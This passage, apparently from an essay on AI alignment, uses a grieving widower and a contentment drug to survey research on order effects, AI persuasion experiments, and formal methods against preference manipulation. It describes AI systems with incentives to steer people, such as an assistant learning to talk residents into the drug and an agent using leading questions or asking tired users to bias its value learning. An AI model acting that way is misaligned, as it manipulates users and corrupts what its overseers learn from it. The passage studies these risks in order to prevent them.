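For the settlement, this casts doubt on simply telling the widower about order effects, asking him to think carefully, and then trusting whatever he says. The philosophers had training, familiarity and an explicit request to consider alternatives, and it didn't help. But nobody showed them the answer they would have given in the other order. An AI that could predict the widower's answer in the other order, or a neighbour who had taken that route, would give him something more useful than a general warning.

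### From fifteen seconds to ten years

These experiments measured answers given within a single questionnaire. Someone who reflects for ten years will come back to the same questions many times, after different books and in different moods. The effect of reading one case before another may fade within days, or it may persist because the order led them to adopt a principle that they then used to interpret everything else.

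The study of philosophers gives a little evidence about longer periods. Many of them had known the trolley problem for years, and the order of the cases still influenced their answers. So people can know a question for years and still be influenced by what they have just read. But the study doesn't show whether the philosophers' lasting views depended on which case they first met as students, which is closer to what the AI needs to know.

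Suppose two groups of 500 residents read the same books about grief in opposite orders. A month later, 60% of one group and 40% of the other think the widower should have his drug. If both groups are at 50% five years later, the order mattered only for a while, but if they are still at 60% and 40%, the effect lasted. The one-month results are the same in both cases. Existing experiments, which measure effects over even shorter periods, show that order can affect people's answers, but they are weak evidence about where ten years of reflection would lead.

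They bear more directly on decisions that people can't take back. The widower may think about the drug for two years, but he takes it on one particular afternoon. Even if his opinion would have drifted back by the weekend, that will be too late. The AI could guard against this with little effort by asking him on several occasions, some soon after he had talked to his daughter and some soon after he had seen the contented neighbour, and acting only if his answers agreed. This would detect a temporary influence but not a lasting one, since a man who adopted P in his first month might give the same answer every time.

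The stakes also differ. Participants in these studies judged invented emergencies involving strangers, while the widower is deciding about his own wife and daughter. He may hold on to his convictions more firmly because he cares so much, or he may be easier to sway because he is desperate.

### Becoming consistent

Some evidence, however, suggests that reflection can reduce disagreement, at least within a person. People sometimes break rules they accept. For example, someone may think her preferences shouldn't go round in a circle, yet prefer a cottage by the lake to one in the woods, the one in the woods to one on the hill, and the one on the hill to the one by the lake. Once she notices, she can change one of these preferences. The economists Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck reported in 2022 that many people revise their choices when they see that those choices violate a principle they endorse.

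This supports process-based kindness, because it means that some changes of mind are corrections by people's own standards. An AI can help with them simply by pointing out the conflict, without saying which preference to give up. But people can become more consistent without coming to agree. The teacher ends up perfectly consistent whether she hears P first or Q first, but the two resulting versions of her disagree with each other on four requests, while each disagrees with her original, inconsistent judgments on only two.

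The woman choosing a cottage has the same difficulty. She can break the circle by reversing any one of her three preferences, and each reversal puts a different cottage at the top. If she first decides that she prefers the lake to the woods and won't reconsider, she has already ruled out the woods. To show that reflection converges, researchers would have to give similar people the same material in different orders and find that they corrected themselves in the same direction.

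### What happens when people talk it over

The residents will do much of their thinking together, and other people's arguments might make up for whatever an individual happened to read first. This seems to depend on who they talk with. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie found that people who talk with others of similar political views tend to end up with more extreme versions of the opinions they started with. By contrast, the political scientist James Fishkin's deliberative polls bring together a broad sample of citizens, with balanced briefing materials and moderators, and he and his colleagues have not found the same regular shift toward extremes. If the AI lets residents choose their own discussion groups, their views may become more extreme. If it mixes the groups and appoints moderators, it may avoid that shift, but it will have decided how people ought to deliberate.

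*A Formal Theory of Democratic Deliberation* (Chung and Duggan, 2019) studies the effect of a discussion's rules mathematically. In its model, a group has a set of positions to consider, such as possible waiting periods, and a set of arguments, each of which ranks the positions from best to worst. One position is the current favourite. Someone proposes another and gives an argument for it, and the proposal can replace the favourite only if that argument ranks it higher.

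Their example is the choice of a car. There are three candidates, and three arguments about which is best:

| Argument | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel economy | Luxury sedan | Minivan | Sports car |
| Cost | Minivan | Sports car | Luxury sedan |
| Performance | Sports car | Luxury sedan | Minivan |

Chung and Duggan call a discussion myopic when the group switches to a proposed alternative whenever the latest argument favours it, regardless of what anyone said earlier. Suppose the family starts with the sports car. The minivan uses less fuel, so they switch to it, and then to the sedan, which uses even less. The sports car is cheaper than the sedan, so they switch back to it, and then to the minivan, which is cheaper still. The sedan performs better than the minivan, so they switch to the sedan, and then to the sports car, which performs best. After six reasonable steps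 they are back where they began, and they can repeat the cycle forever.

Chung and Duggan prove that, if every argument keeps getting its turn, a discussion of this type can settle only on a position that no argument ranks below another position. Often no such position exists. The discussion may then keep returning to many different positions, sometimes including one that every argument ranks below the same alternative. If the residents discussed the waiting period like this, they might change it every winter, and the decision an AI acted on would depend on the month in which it asked.

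In a constructive discussion, the group also keeps track of how it has used each argument. Once it has used an argument to justify a position, it can use that argument again only for a position that ranks even higher on it. If the family has already chosen the minivan on cost, nobody can later bring back the sports car on the grounds that it is cheaper than the sedan. With a finite number of positions, the group can use each argument only a limited number of times, so the discussion has to end. It ends on a position that ranks first on at least one argument.

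The order of the arguments still matters. In each of these discussions, the family starts with the sedan and uses all three arguments once:

| Order of arguments | Cars they favour in turn | Final choice |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, performance, fuel economy | Minivan, sports car, sedan | Sedan |
| Performance, fuel economy, cost | Sports car, sedan, minivan | Minivan |
| Cost, fuel economy, performance | Minivan, sedan, sports car | Sports car |

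The family chooses the car that the last argument ranks highest, because by then the other two arguments have already justified their own top-ranked cars and nobody can use them to reopen the choice. Chung and Duggan prove more generally that if every argument ranks all the positions, any position that some argument puts first can be the conclusion of a constructive discussion. Everyone in the family agrees that the discussion is over, and they may feel that they have been thorough, but a different order would have left them just as sure about another car.

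### Making order irrelevant

Debate, Chung and Duggan's remaining kind of discussion, does remove path dependence. Two people with directly opposed preferences take turns proposing positions and choosing arguments, under the same rule as in constructive discussion. Each wants the best possible final position for themselves, remembers everything said, and anticipates the other's replies. If both play as well as they can, the debate ends at the same position whichever one they start from.

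That place is a compromise. When the number of arguments is odd, the debate ends at the middle position in a list of the positions each argument most supports, arranged in the order of one debater's preferences, which is the reverse of the other's. Suppose the residents have five arguments about how long people should wait before permanently altering their minds. Two most support no wait, one most supports a year, and two most support ten years. A debater who wants the shortest possible wait and one who wants the longest will end up at one year. Neither can gain by opening with a clever proposal, because the other will know how to answer it.

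Christiano wanted to protect deliberation from competition, but in this model competition makes the result independent of order. In a constructive discussion, an outsider or an accident sets the sequence of arguments, whereas in a debate two opponents set it and each prevents the other from exploiting it. Debate is therefore an improvement for someone who worries that the settlement's AI will schedule the conversations to suit itself.

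But the result still depends on the list of arguments. Suppose residents who oppose any wait find two more arguments that put no wait first. Four of the seven arguments now favour no wait, so the debate ends at no wait. The new arguments might be important, or they might be one old argument split into three: grief hurts, spoils sleep, and makes people bad company. Someone has to decide when two arguments are the same. Whoever supplies the arguments also has considerable influence over where the middle lies, which matters a great deal if the AI supplies them.

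The result also depends on what the debaters disagree about. Each of the three cars comes first on one argument, so the car both spouses rank second wins. If one spouse likes the sedan best and the sports car least, and the other has the opposite preferences, they buy the minivan. If one likes the minivan best and the other the sedan, and both rank the sports car second, they buy the sports car. The arguments are the same for both couples, and the starting point makes no difference. In the settlement, somebody would have to choose two people to speak for 1,000, most of whom don't disagree on a single scale.

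A debate would be even less help against the order effects that worried Sobel and Rosati. In the model, each argument ranks the positions the same way throughout, so the model leaves out arguments that change the people who hear them and how they respond to the next one. The widower's daughter and the contented neighbour could debate in front of him with perfect skill, and he might still give more weight to the daughter because he had spent the month before the debate at her house.

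So an AI can make some kinds of order irrelevant, but only by choosing a procedure that does so. It could hold a debate, weigh all the principles at once with a rule for ties, or judge every possible life by the values people have today. Each procedure removes a different arbitrary influence and gives a different answer. Leaving the order to chance is also a choice of procedure, but if the AI tosses a coin to decide whether the teacher hears P or Q first, it favours neither principle. In Rawls's terms, the teacher might accept the result as she would a fair bet, provided that her values don't determine an answer.

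Other people may have less reason to accept it. The teacher's opinion is one of many, and she can change it next year if somebody shows her the list of her first judgments. But if the AI acts on it in the meantime and gives the mother the means to forget her son, the mother will have nothing left to reconsider. For a request like the mother's, the AI could at least ask the teacher to argue the case again in reverse order before anybody relies on her answer.

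## Can an AI supply information without steering?

Hearing both sides again in reverse order wouldn't reveal what both had left out. The widower will learn most of what he knows about the drug from the assistant, so what it says may matter more than the order it says it in. One evening he asks it whether he would still love his daughter if he took the drug.

Suppose the assistant has records of 200 parents who took it. Nearly all of them say they love their children as much as before. Many of the children say that their parent now stays cheerful whatever happens to them, and that they no longer call home with bad news. The assistant could honestly answer his question with either fact, and his mood that night would probably depend on which one he heard.

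If the assistant mentions both, it still has to decide how vividly to describe them. It could say that 60% of the children noticed a change, or tell him about a woman who rang her father from hospital and heard how lovely it was to have a call. It could also describe waking up without the sick feeling he has had every morning since the funeral. Sobel's argument for giving people an accurate picture of their options favours description over statistics, but nobody can describe everything equally vividly in one evening.

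He replies that on the drug he could at least look after her, instead of crying in the kitchen while she makes dinner. The assistant might point out that grief usually eases without a drug. If it challenges only his reasons for taking the drug, he will keep his reasons against it because nobody tested them. If it challenges everything, he may conclude that it wants him to go on suffering.

The assistant must also decide what to tell him that he didn't ask about. It clearly should tell him that the effect is permanent. It is less clear whether it should mention that many widowers remarry, or suggest that he tell his daughter what he is considering. Any of these might change his mind, and he can't object if the assistant leaves out something he has never heard of.

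Selection can have a large effect even when every statement is true. Suppose ten facts bear on his decision. Each of the five in favour doubles his odds of wanting the drug, and each of the five against halves them. If he starts out undecided and hears all ten, he ends up undecided. If he hears only three in favour, his odds rise to 8 to 1, or about an 89% chance of wanting the drug. Hearing only three against would leave him at about 11%. He could allow for this if he knew how the assistant chose the facts, as people do with a salesman. Giving him equal numbers from each side would also work here, but only because the evidence is evenly divided. If eight facts favoured waiting and two favoured the drug, equal numbers would mislead him.

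### Insight and manipulation

The assistant might accept that it influences him and try only to avoid manipulating him. Carlsmith's truthful novel, which turns altruists into egoists, shows why this is hard, because reading it changes how people judge it. Carlsmith pairs it with a case that involves no argument. People who spend time in a bliss-inducing machine regularly come to see that time as the highest good. The machine gives their brains very strong reward signals, but of the same kind they get from travel, good food or falling in love. A woman who now cares most about things other than pleasure learns that the machine would change her mind too. It might give her an addiction she would be glad to have, or it might show her how good these experiences really are for her.

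The widower would face this question if he tried the drug for a month. Afterwards he might say that he finally understood what peace was like, while his daughter said that the drug had taken control of him. They could disagree about this even if they agreed on everything that had happened in his brain and everything he had read. The month taught him something if enjoying a thing is good evidence that it is good for him, but it damaged his ability to decide if his earlier judgments about his marriage should carry more weight. The assistant needs a view on this before it can recommend the trial as a source of information.

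One test for steering is whether the method would have worked for any message. This test catches hypnosis but misses a novel that influences readers through what it says. It might also count ordinary conversation with an AI as steering, because AI systems have turned out to be good at moving people in whichever direction someone chooses.

### How far conversation moves people

The largest experiments are about politics. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to language models about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The models had instructions to argue for a position, and in the average condition they moved people 9.4 points towards it, relative to a control group. The researchers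 estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, and 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start. A month after talking to one of the models, GPT-4o, people retained 36% to 42% of the effect.

Hackenburg and colleagues tried eight persuasion strategies, and giving people a lot of facts and evidence worked better than storytelling, moral appeals or any of the others. Tailoring the conversation to personal details added less than a point. But the most persuasive models became less accurate when told to focus on information. The share of accurate claims from one version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62%. Telling a model to invent facts didn't make it significantly more persuasive, which suggests that the false claims came from making so many claims and weren't what changed people's minds.

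This raises a difficulty for process-based kindness, because one of the main things it offers is an assistant with plenty of information. An honest assistant could avoid the inaccuracy, but it might still persuade people by telling them so many things.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), several of the same researchers then analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI moved people 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. These limits cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of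 the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

Among 2,782 people who rated the issues again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. If persuasion about the drug fades as political persuasion does, a resident who waited a year after a persuasive conversation before deciding whether to take the drug would escape most of the conversation's influence, but one who took it the same evening would not.

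These participants had agreed to discuss a subject that the researchers chose. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied something closer to ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot that 3,160 people could use for whatever they liked. For eight weeks, it covertly argued against some users' views on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. This moved their opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point.

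The covert version failed partly because the chatbot had few openings to bring up basic income, and 40% of the people assigned to it never saw the subject mentioned. But people whose habits gave the chatbot more openings didn't change their views any more than others did, so passing remarks may have little effect. This should reassure anyone who fears that an assistant will slip praise for contentment into unrelated conversations.

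It is less reassuring about the widower, who asks for the drug every day. A smaller test by Velez and colleagues resembles his situation more closely. They paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some a balanced account and others a more favourable one. The favourable account moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations relative to the balanced one, and a difference of 0.101 remained three weeks later. So when people ask about a subject, a slant in the answer can affect their opinions for weeks, though the effect here was fairly small.

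There is less evidence about moral judgments. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work. A chatbot then tried to raise low ratings and lower high ones. On a nine-point scale, the low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and the high ones fell from 7.5 to 7.1. Both changes persisted among the 47 people who returned two weeks later.

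Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people rate the same thing again. The acts that people discussed with a neutral chatbot had middling ratings to begin with, so their stability doesn't rule out this drift, although Teng and colleagues report further analyses that do. They also infer that participants didn't notice the influence, because participants found both chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. That is weak evidence, since people can like a salesman even when they know he is trying to persuade them.

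People may also mistake the source of an idea. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) warns that users may absorb a model's arguments and believe they have only clarified their own views. If so, the widower could sincerely say that he had worked everything out himself, and the AI couldn't take this as proof that the assistant hadn't influenced him.

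In nearly all these experiments, the researchers gave the AI a side and people's views moved towards it. If a method that works for any message is manipulation, then much of this was manipulation, including conversations in which every sentence was true. By that definition, a good barrister is manipulative too. Somebody told both the barrister and these models which side to argue before they looked at the facts, so an obvious remedy is an assistant that doesn't have a side.

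### Taking away the motive

An assistant can come to favor one choice even if nobody intended it to. Suppose the settlement's AI trains the assistant to make residents satisfied. People who want the drug and get it are extremely satisfied, so the assistant might learn to talk residents into wanting it.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to remove this kind of motive without deciding what people should want. They call part of the world delicate if it is hard to say what would be good for it and easy to do harm by influencing it deliberately. A person's political beliefs might be an example. They then draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The AI has an incentive to control a person's preferences if the arrows form a path from its action, through those preferences, to its reward. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024)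 uses a similar condition in a formal account of intention, under which an agent causes an outcome intentionally only if the outcome helps it achieve something it values.

The assistant's words will affect the widower whatever the diagram shows, so Farquhar and colleagues cut the path only in the AI's calculations. Z(a) stands for the preferences he would have after action a, and R for the reward. An ordinary AI picks the action with the highest expected value of R(a, Z(a)). An AI with a path-specific objective chooses a default action, d, and picks the action with the highest expected value of R(a, Z(d)). It considers the action's other effects but assumes his preferences will be what they would have been after d.

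Suppose the assistant can spend the evening reading his wife's letters with him or telling him how well people do on the drug. The letters would leave him wanting to go on mourning, while the talk would leave him wanting the drug. His satisfaction would be:

| What the assistant does | If he wants to go on mourning | If he wants the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the letters with him | 6 | 5 |
| Talks about the drug | 4 | 9 |

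An ordinary assistant compares 6 with 9 and talks about the drug. Under the method, if the default is an evening alone, after which he would want to go on mourning, the assistant scores both actions in the mourning column, compares 6 with 4, and reads the letters. If the default is an evening with the contented neighbour, after which he would want the drug, it compares 5 with 9 and talks about the drug. The method removes any reward for changing his mind, but the choice of default still determines what the assistant does.

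Farquhar and colleagues suggest several ways to set this baseline. The AI could simulate what would happen under some trustworthy policy, assume that preferences will develop as they usually do, or freeze them as they are now. Freezing them would mean judging the next thirty years by what the widower wanted two months after the funeral. Simulating an evening alone may not be neutral either, because leaving a grieving man by himself also affects him.

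The method still lets an AI respond when people change for other reasons. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts, while a person blocks the shortest path. The agent won't push the person into a river, but if the person falls in anyway, it will take the short path. Similarly, the assistant could help a man whose neighbour had convinced him to want the drug, but it would have no incentive to convince him itself.

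The AI also has to decide which parts of a person to treat as delicate, and Farquhar and colleagues call this a complicated ethical decision. His wish for the drug seems delicate. But if the AI also treats his belief that the effect wears off after a year as delicate, the assistant gets no credit for any benefit that comes from correcting that belief. The AI could treat factual beliefs as not delicate, or reward accurate answers directly. Either way, telling him that the effect is permanent will probably change what he wants, so the AI can't protect his wishes from every influence while also keeping him well informed.

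An AI with no incentive to change people's preferences can still change them. Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives, which are designed to remove that incentive, in a simulated article recommender whose users gradually became more interested in whatever they saw. The method slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

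The method is therefore safe only if side effects are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a case to a puzzle box, which opens when someone presses the right spots but withstands clumsy handling. The weak effect of passing remarks about basic income suggests that political opinions are somewhat resistant to accidental influence, but nobody has shown this for a man's attitude to his grief in the weeks after a funeral.

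### Choosing which self to satisfy

An AI could include its influence on people's preferences in its calculations, instead of hiding it, and decide which of their changing preferences to serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) provides a formal way to do this. In the usual model of an AI's decisions, a single function R(s, a, s′) gives the reward when action a turns situation s into s′. The paper replaces it with a family of functions R_θ, where θ is a person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. As in Kanwal and Tran's model, the AI's action can change both the situation and the state of mind.

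One event can now have several values, depending on which θ is used to evaluate it. In the paper's example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob would currently rate this at −100, but it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who would rate each further exposure at +100. With daily exposure, his ratings would total −100 after the first day, 0 after the second and +100 after the third. An AI that tries to satisfy Bob at each moment will therefore convert him if it plans at least three days ahead.

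Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for a person who has two possible sets of preferences and can't go back after changing. If the new preferences allow a higher average reward than the old ones, an AI that aims to satisfy whatever preferences the person has at each moment will have an incentive to cause the change, provided it plans far enough ahead. The contentment drug fits these conditions almost exactly. An AI planning a week ahead might leave the widower alone, but one planning forty years ahead would have an incentive to get him on the drug as soon as possible.

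Planning only for the short term isn't safe either, because some bad influence gets results immediately. Clickbait gets clicks now but makes people distrust the system later, so a short-sighted AI will use it even though a more far-sighted one may avoid it.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that an AI might pursue when preferences change. Applied to the widower, they could go wrong as follows:

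| What the AI tries to satisfy | What could happen to the widower |
|---|---|
| His preferences at each moment | The AI persuades him early, to get as many contented years as possible |
| His final preferences | The AI gets him onto the drug by any means, since he will approve afterwards |
| His initial preferences | The AI judges his whole life by what he wanted in his first months of grief |
| The preferences he would have had without the AI | He gets no credit for any wiser preferences that the AI helps him to reach |
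| His preferences at each moment, without changing how they develop | The AI can hardly answer a question |
| His preferences now, ignoring later effects | The AI says whatever soothes him tonight |
| One privileged set of preferences | Somebody has to choose the set |
| Every set of preferences he might come to have, none of which may rate the result below inaction | The AI may have to do nothing |

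All eight approaches either risk influence that people wouldn't want or can make the AI too cautious to be much use. Three of them also require the AI to know what would happen if it did nothing. Carroll and colleagues use the same comparison to define influence, saying that an AI influences someone's preferences if they develop differently from how they would have without its intervention. The other five instead favour some moment or version of the person. Satisfying a privileged set of preferences can itself be an idealization, and Carroll and colleagues cite Yudkowsky's proposal for extrapolating what people would want as an example.

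Serving a person's initial preferences looks like the safest objective, but it can also give an AI a reason to create new ones. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, but who will hate the life once he has it. An AI serving his initial preferences makes him a poet, then ignores the new preferences this creates and keeps him one, however miserable he becomes.

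The formal model can't distinguish good influence from bad. If a boy hates piano lessons until he learns to play and then loves them, his ratings could be the same as Bob's, yet most people would feel quite differently about the teacher. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the structure of a problem may not be enough to identify the right objective. This is Carlsmith's difficulty with the novel, expressed in numbers. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of which self to serve.

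### Asking a question to get an answer

Unlike the AI discussed so far, which knew its objective, an AI that is still learning what people value can also steer them by influencing what it learns. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) analyses an agent that gives each of several possible sets of values a probability of being correct, and updates these probabilities as evidence comes in. The agent picks the action that does best on average across the sets, weighted by their probabilities.

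Armstrong's main example is an agent that is evenly split between thinking it should bake cakes and thinking it should kill people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It knows that if it asks, somebody will tell it that baking cakes is right, and it will then bake one cake and score 1. If it doesn't ask, it will stay undecided, cause three deaths, and score half of three, or 1.5. It therefore avoids asking. If it could have baked three cakes or caused only one death, it would have been eager to ask.

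The settlement's AI could have a milder version of this motive. Suppose it is unsure whether the widower values contentment or company, and contentment is much easier to provide. It might put off asking him because it expects him to say company, or ask in a way that makes him more likely to say contentment. Armstrong lists several techniques, including leading questions, ambiguous wording, and catching people when they are tired. An AI could even choose between the switch and footbridge trolley cases depending on which principle it hoped to learn.

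To prevent this, Armstrong proposes a condition called conservation of expected ethics. Whatever the agent does, its confidence that a given set of values is correct must stay the same on average. A single answer may change that confidence a lot, but the agent can't choose its actions to push that confidence in a particular direction.

Suppose the widower would say yes to the drug with probability 0.4 at noon and 0.8 at three in the morning. If the AI takes any yes as proof of what he values, it can set its own expected confidence at 40% or 80% by choosing when to ask. To satisfy the condition, it has to allow for the hour and treat a yes at three in the morning as weaker evidence than a yes at noon.

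Even that isn't quite enough. Someone might tell the agent only that the right option is the harder one. This wouldn't favour cake or death on average, but the agent would still rather not know, because it would then have to do the harder thing. Armstrong therefore requires the condition to hold given any fact, h, as well. For every set of values u and every action a:

E[P(u is correct | h, a)] = P(u is correct | h)

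This stops the agent from biasing what it learns, but the calculation requires a rule that assigns probabilities to different values in each possible course of events, and Armstrong assumes the agent already has one. In the settlement, the rule would specify how much a request at three in the morning reveals about what the widower really values, so it would contain much of the standard the AI was trying to avoid. The agent's starting probabilities also serve as its baseline.

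Armstrong also describes an indifferent agent, which pursues one set of values until a change and another afterwards, and gains nothing by encouraging or preventing the change. Such an agent wouldn't need to manipulate anyone to keep its old values. But its designers would still have to specify which changes it should accept, so that it doesn't adopt new values from anyone who demands them.

### Influence without an aim

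Even if all of this worked, the assistant would still influence people unintentionally. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) argues that a model's political leanings affect its answers even when users can't see any sign of them. One of its examples is Google's chatbot Bard, which declined to answer questions about Putin in Russian but answered them in English. Russian and English speakers would have learned different things, whether or not anyone intended that.

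Such influence is enough to make the case of the critics of process-based kindness, as long as it affects people's decisions and the AI then treats those decisions as settling what to do. The AI's procedure can favour contentment even if nobody designed it to. Similarly, a teacher who marks essays in alphabetical order and gets stricter as she tires will favour Abbott over Young, although she has nothing against Young.

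Steering requires more than influence, because someone who steers is aiming at a result. If the assistant talked the widower into taking the drug because that was its goal, his yes mostly reflects that goal. If it influenced him by accident, his yes still carries information about him, mixed with the effects of whatever he happened to hear. Path-specific objectives and Armstrong's condition could therefore largely answer the accusation of steering. They don't answer the critics' argument, because somebody still has to choose the default action or the rule for interpreting evidence.

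How much that argument matters depends on how large the unintended influence is. The persuasion experiments don't measure this directly, because in each one the researchers told at least one version of the AI to take a side. A better test would use only assistants told to be accurate and balanced. The settlement's AI could have five teams each write one, assign 200 residents to each assistant, and later ask who wanted the drug. If about 30% of every group wanted it, it would hardly matter which assistant people had. If the share ranged from 15% to 50%, choosing an assistant would come close to choosing the result, even though no team meant to influence anyone.

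The AI would still need a standard for a good answer. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that an assistant should follow the norms of its role instead of trying to match those preferences. They want the people affected to negotiate the norms. The residents might decide, for example, that the assistant must mention permanent effects even if nobody asks, as a good pharmacist would. This standard covers how the assistant answers questions but leaves open whether the widower should take the drug.

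They might also require the assistant to disclose how it chose what to say. After telling the widower what the parents reported about loving their children, it would add that it had left out what the children said, and offer to show him. If he is too tired to read it that evening, he can ask for it in the morning.

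## Are resources, protection or being left alone neutral?

An AI that worried about steering people with words could talk less and provide resources and protection instead, such as giving the widower energy and safety without telling him anything about the drug. It could also try to leave each resident with as many options as possible to choose from, but it would then need a way to tell which of two sets of options offers more.

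### Counting options

Sometimes this is easy. If one menu contains everything on another plus something else, it offers at least as much freedom. *Ranking Sets of Objects*, a survey of economists' work on the subject, treats this as beyond dispute. But the settlement's energy budget is limited, so the AI will often have to give up one thing to provide another. If it can heat a swimming pool or a workshop but not both, each choice allows some activities that the other doesn't.

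Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, set out three plausible axioms for comparing such menus:

1. Any two menus with a single option offer equal freedom, because neither gives any choice.
2. Two different options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change how they compare.

They proved that anyone who accepts all three, and whose comparisons are consistent with one another, has to rank menus by the number of options on them. Suppose the widower can visit his daughter or go fishing on a good Sunday, and can eat gravel or sleep in a ditch on a bad one. The visit alone ties with gravel alone, and adding fishing to both preserves the tie, so {visit, fishing} ties with {gravel, fishing}. Fishing alone also ties with the ditch alone, and adding gravel to both makes {gravel, fishing}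 tie with {gravel, ditch}. Both Sundays tie with {gravel, fishing}, so they offer equal freedom. If the AI adds a third option to the bad Sunday, such as being hit on the thumb with a hammer, the bad Sunday offers more freedom than the good one by this ranking.

Pattanaik and Xu weren't recommending that we measure freedom by counting options. Van Hees (2004) explains in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* that they found counting so naive that they thought at least one axiom had to be rejected. They suspected the one that says adding the same option to two menus doesn't change how their freedom compares. Someone who can travel only by train has as little choice as someone who can travel only in a blue car. If both can now use a red car as well, the axiom implies that they are still equally free, although only the train traveller has gained more than a choice of colour.

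The ranking is hard to repair by taking account of how different the options are. Suppose a new option adds more freedom the further it is from the nearest option already on the menu. Van Hees's example of evenly spaced options is holidays in Greece lasting one, two, three or four weeks. Ann can have only the one-week holiday and Ben only the four-week one, so they start out equal. Offering both of them three weeks helps Ann more, because three is further from one than from four. Offering both of them two weeks then helps them equally, since each already has an option one week away. So Ann's {1, 2, 3} offers more freedom than Ben's {2, 3, 4}. But if they get the two-week option before the three-week one, the same reasoning implies the opposite. Van Hees proves that measuring from the furthest option leads to a similar contradiction.

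The economist Amartya Sen thought the real mistake was to ignore what people prefer. Gravel adds nothing to the widower's freedom because he would never want it. *Freedom of Opportunity* (Ryan 2012) reviews several rankings that use preferences. The simplest values a menu by its best option, so the other options add nothing. Others use a list of possible preferences, which somebody may have to draw up. *Ranking Sets of Objects* describes two ways to combine the quality of options with their number. One puts number first, so any two poor options beat one excellent option, while the other puts quality first and uses number only to break ties.

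The AI could ask the widower to cross out the options he would never use, but he might cross out company in the first month and miss it in the third. It can avoid judging his options only if it adds to them and removes none. Even then, a new option can change the old ones. Once the drug is available, going on grieving means turning it down, and his neighbours may ask him why he did.

### Options measured in bits

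Computer scientists have a measure that doesn't require a list of options. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined a person's empowerment as the maximum mutual information between the person's actions and later states of the world:

empowerment = max I(A; S′), where I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

A is the action, S′ is the later state, and H is uncertainty, measured in bits. H(S′) is an observer's uncertainty about the later state before learning what the person does, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains after learning it. The maximum is over all the ways the person might choose between actions. A prisoner whose day goes the same way whatever he does has an empowerment of zero.

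Suppose the widower can reliably bring about any one of eight outcomes tomorrow. His empowerment is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. The AI then puts eight poisons in his kitchen, each of which would kill him in a different way. He can now bring about 16 outcomes, so his empowerment rises to log₂ 16, or 4 bits. Giving him eight new things he would love to do would have raised it by the same amount.

If the AI treated all the deaths as one outcome, he would have nine outcomes in all, and the poisons would raise his empowerment to only about 3.17 bits. That is more sensible, but the AI would have to decide that the differences between the poisons don't matter and that the differences between his other outcomes do. Looking further ahead would also help, because a dead man can't bring about anything. But the AI would still gain by giving him the poisons if it were confident he wouldn't take them.

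The contentment drug is also hard to assess with this measure. A contented widower can still visit his daughter and go fishing, and if grief is keeping him in bed, he may be able to do more on the drug than off it. His empowerment may then go up if the AI counts only what happens outside his head. If it also counts his moods, he loses every state in which he is unhappy. The AI has to decide whether being able to be sad is a freedom before it can tell whether the drug leaves him freer.

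Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, offer a measure based on goals. The AI doesn't try to learn what a person wants. It considers many goals that the person might have and estimates the probability, V, of achieving each one. The person's power is

W = log₂ (sum of V² over all the goals)

Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ 2, or 1 bit, while someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four possible results in all, has log₂ (4 × ¼), or 0 bits. Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to outcomes people can rely on.

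The measure also accounts for people choosing badly. If every option leads to a different outcome, the best number to offer is about e^β − 1, where β is how reliably the person picks what they want. If β is 2 for the grieving widower and 3 for his neighbour, the AI should offer him about 6 options and her about 19. This is kinder than overwhelming him with choices, but how many he gets depends on the AI's opinion of his judgement.

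Heitzig and Potham also tested the idea in a small simulated grid with one person behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the AI learned to fetch a key, unlock the door and get out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. This supports process-based kindness, since the AI helped without any theory of what the person should want. But the grid had no other people and no dangerous options.

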